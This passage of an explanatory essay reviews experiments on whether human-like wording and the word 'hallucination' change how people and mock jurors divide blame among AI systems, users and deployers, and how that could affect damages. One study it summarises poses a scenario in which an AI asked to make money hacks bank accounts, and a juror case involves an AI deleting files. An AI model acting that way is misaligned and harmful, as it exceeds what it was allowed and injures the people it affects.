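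A larger experiment found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plainer wording. For example, one version referred to "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

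For each of the three parties, the results were 6.4 to 7.3 times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had the kind of effect the researchers thought plausible. On average, participants held the user most responsible and the AI least, whichever version they read. The wording also had no clear effect on their confidence in safety testing or their view of AI's impact on society. The researchers did not ask whether participants supported regulation.

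The result counts against the idea that human-like language in general quickly changes whom people blame, but it does not directly test the complaint about "hallucination". The word did not appear in the human-like text about language models, although Hou and colleagues mention it as an example of what worries critics. They changed the wording of the background articles, but everyone read the same descriptions of the harms. Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and became more pessimistic about its effect on society, which shows that one reading session can change some opinions. Even those articles produced no clear change in views on responsibility, so ranking three parties may be too crude a measure to detect small shifts. Repeated exposure over several years could have a larger effect than one session.

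### Stronger cues and the problem of divided blame

Making an AI seem human in more obvious ways does appear to increase the blame or credit people give it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a 2020 experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to an image generator when the text described it as an artist instead of a tool. Mello et al. had 430 people read about an AI home assistant's good and bad actions, and human-like descriptions increased the blame they placed on it. In a separate study of 309 people, participants also trusted a chatbot more when it used more human-like language.

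In the home assistant study, people who held the AI more responsible tended to hold its maker less responsible (a correlation of −0.68). This correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that the human-like descriptions caused anyone to blame the company less. Some participants may have been more inclined than others to blame a machine, whatever description they read.

The way researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments by Joo in which some participants learned an AI's name, age, height and hobby. People blamed an AI considerably more if they thought it had a human-like mind. They gave the company less blame when they had to divide it, but not when they rated each party separately.

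The difference is partly arithmetic. If people have 100 points to share out and give the AI 30 instead of 10, the other parties must lose 20 between them. With separate ratings, the AI can gain 20 points while the company loses none. A fixed total also can't reveal the outcome Marwala fears, in which people blame nobody for the error, because the points must add up to 100.

This limits what these experiments can show about "hallucination". A name and a hobby make an AI resemble a person who could have behaved better, but people rarely blame someone for hallucinating. The word might therefore reduce blame for both the AI and the company. To test this, researchers would need to give people the same false answer, call it a hallucination for only half of them, and ask everyone to rate the AI's blame and the company's blame separately.

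### Whether people need to see a mind

The first step of the critics' argument has some support, since how companies present a chatbot can change how much of a mind people see in it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), the mental capacities people attributed to language models depended on how videos presented the models. It is less clear that blame depends on these beliefs.

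In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both of their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI itself. But the amount they assigned was at most weakly related to how far they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero).

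The jurors also blamed the AI more often in the two cases where its deployer had helped to cause the harm (37% and 40% of responses) than in the two where the deployer had not (10% and 16%). Some may have been blaming the AI as a faulty product rather than as a mind. One wrote that the AI was at fault for deleting files, but could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

People can blame an AI heavily without any suggestion that it hallucinated. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. The AI's choice of a harmful method for an innocent request may have influenced these scores more than any word for the error.

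People also don't always forget the humans behind a system. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they discussed responsibility. One also thought that making up an entire article was different from confusing a time zone. That comment supports the complaint that the word groups different errors together more than it supports the complaint about the metaphor.

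### From blame to liability

Public blame may drive away a company's customers or lead to new laws, but it does not decide a lawsuit. Judges start with legal rules about duty, fault and harm, and courts have refused to let deployers treat their chatbots as independent parties. Ordinary ideas about blame are most likely to affect damages through juries, which in many American cases decide how much fault each party bears.

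The mock-jury study shows how that could happen even when everyone follows the rule that an AI cannot be at fault. After the jurors had divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors gave the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, then reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways:

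| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who gave more to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 responses where jurors had assigned fault to the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with a larger share than if the deployer had absorbed all of the AI's fault. This standard is demanding because it counts a proportional increase as a shift away from the deployer. If proportional increases are acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The researchers did not vary the wording, so their results don't show whether "hallucination" would make such shifts more common.

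The consequences depend on the law that applies. Suppose the victim lost $100,000. Where a court reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, the last juror's answer would entitle the victim to $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the juror had assigned the AI's share to the deployer. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any fault receives nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that victims should be able to collect all the compensation they are due from any careless deployer or user of generative AI. The victim could then recover the full $75,000 from the deployer if the user had no money, but would still be $15,000 worse off because the juror moved blame onto the victim.
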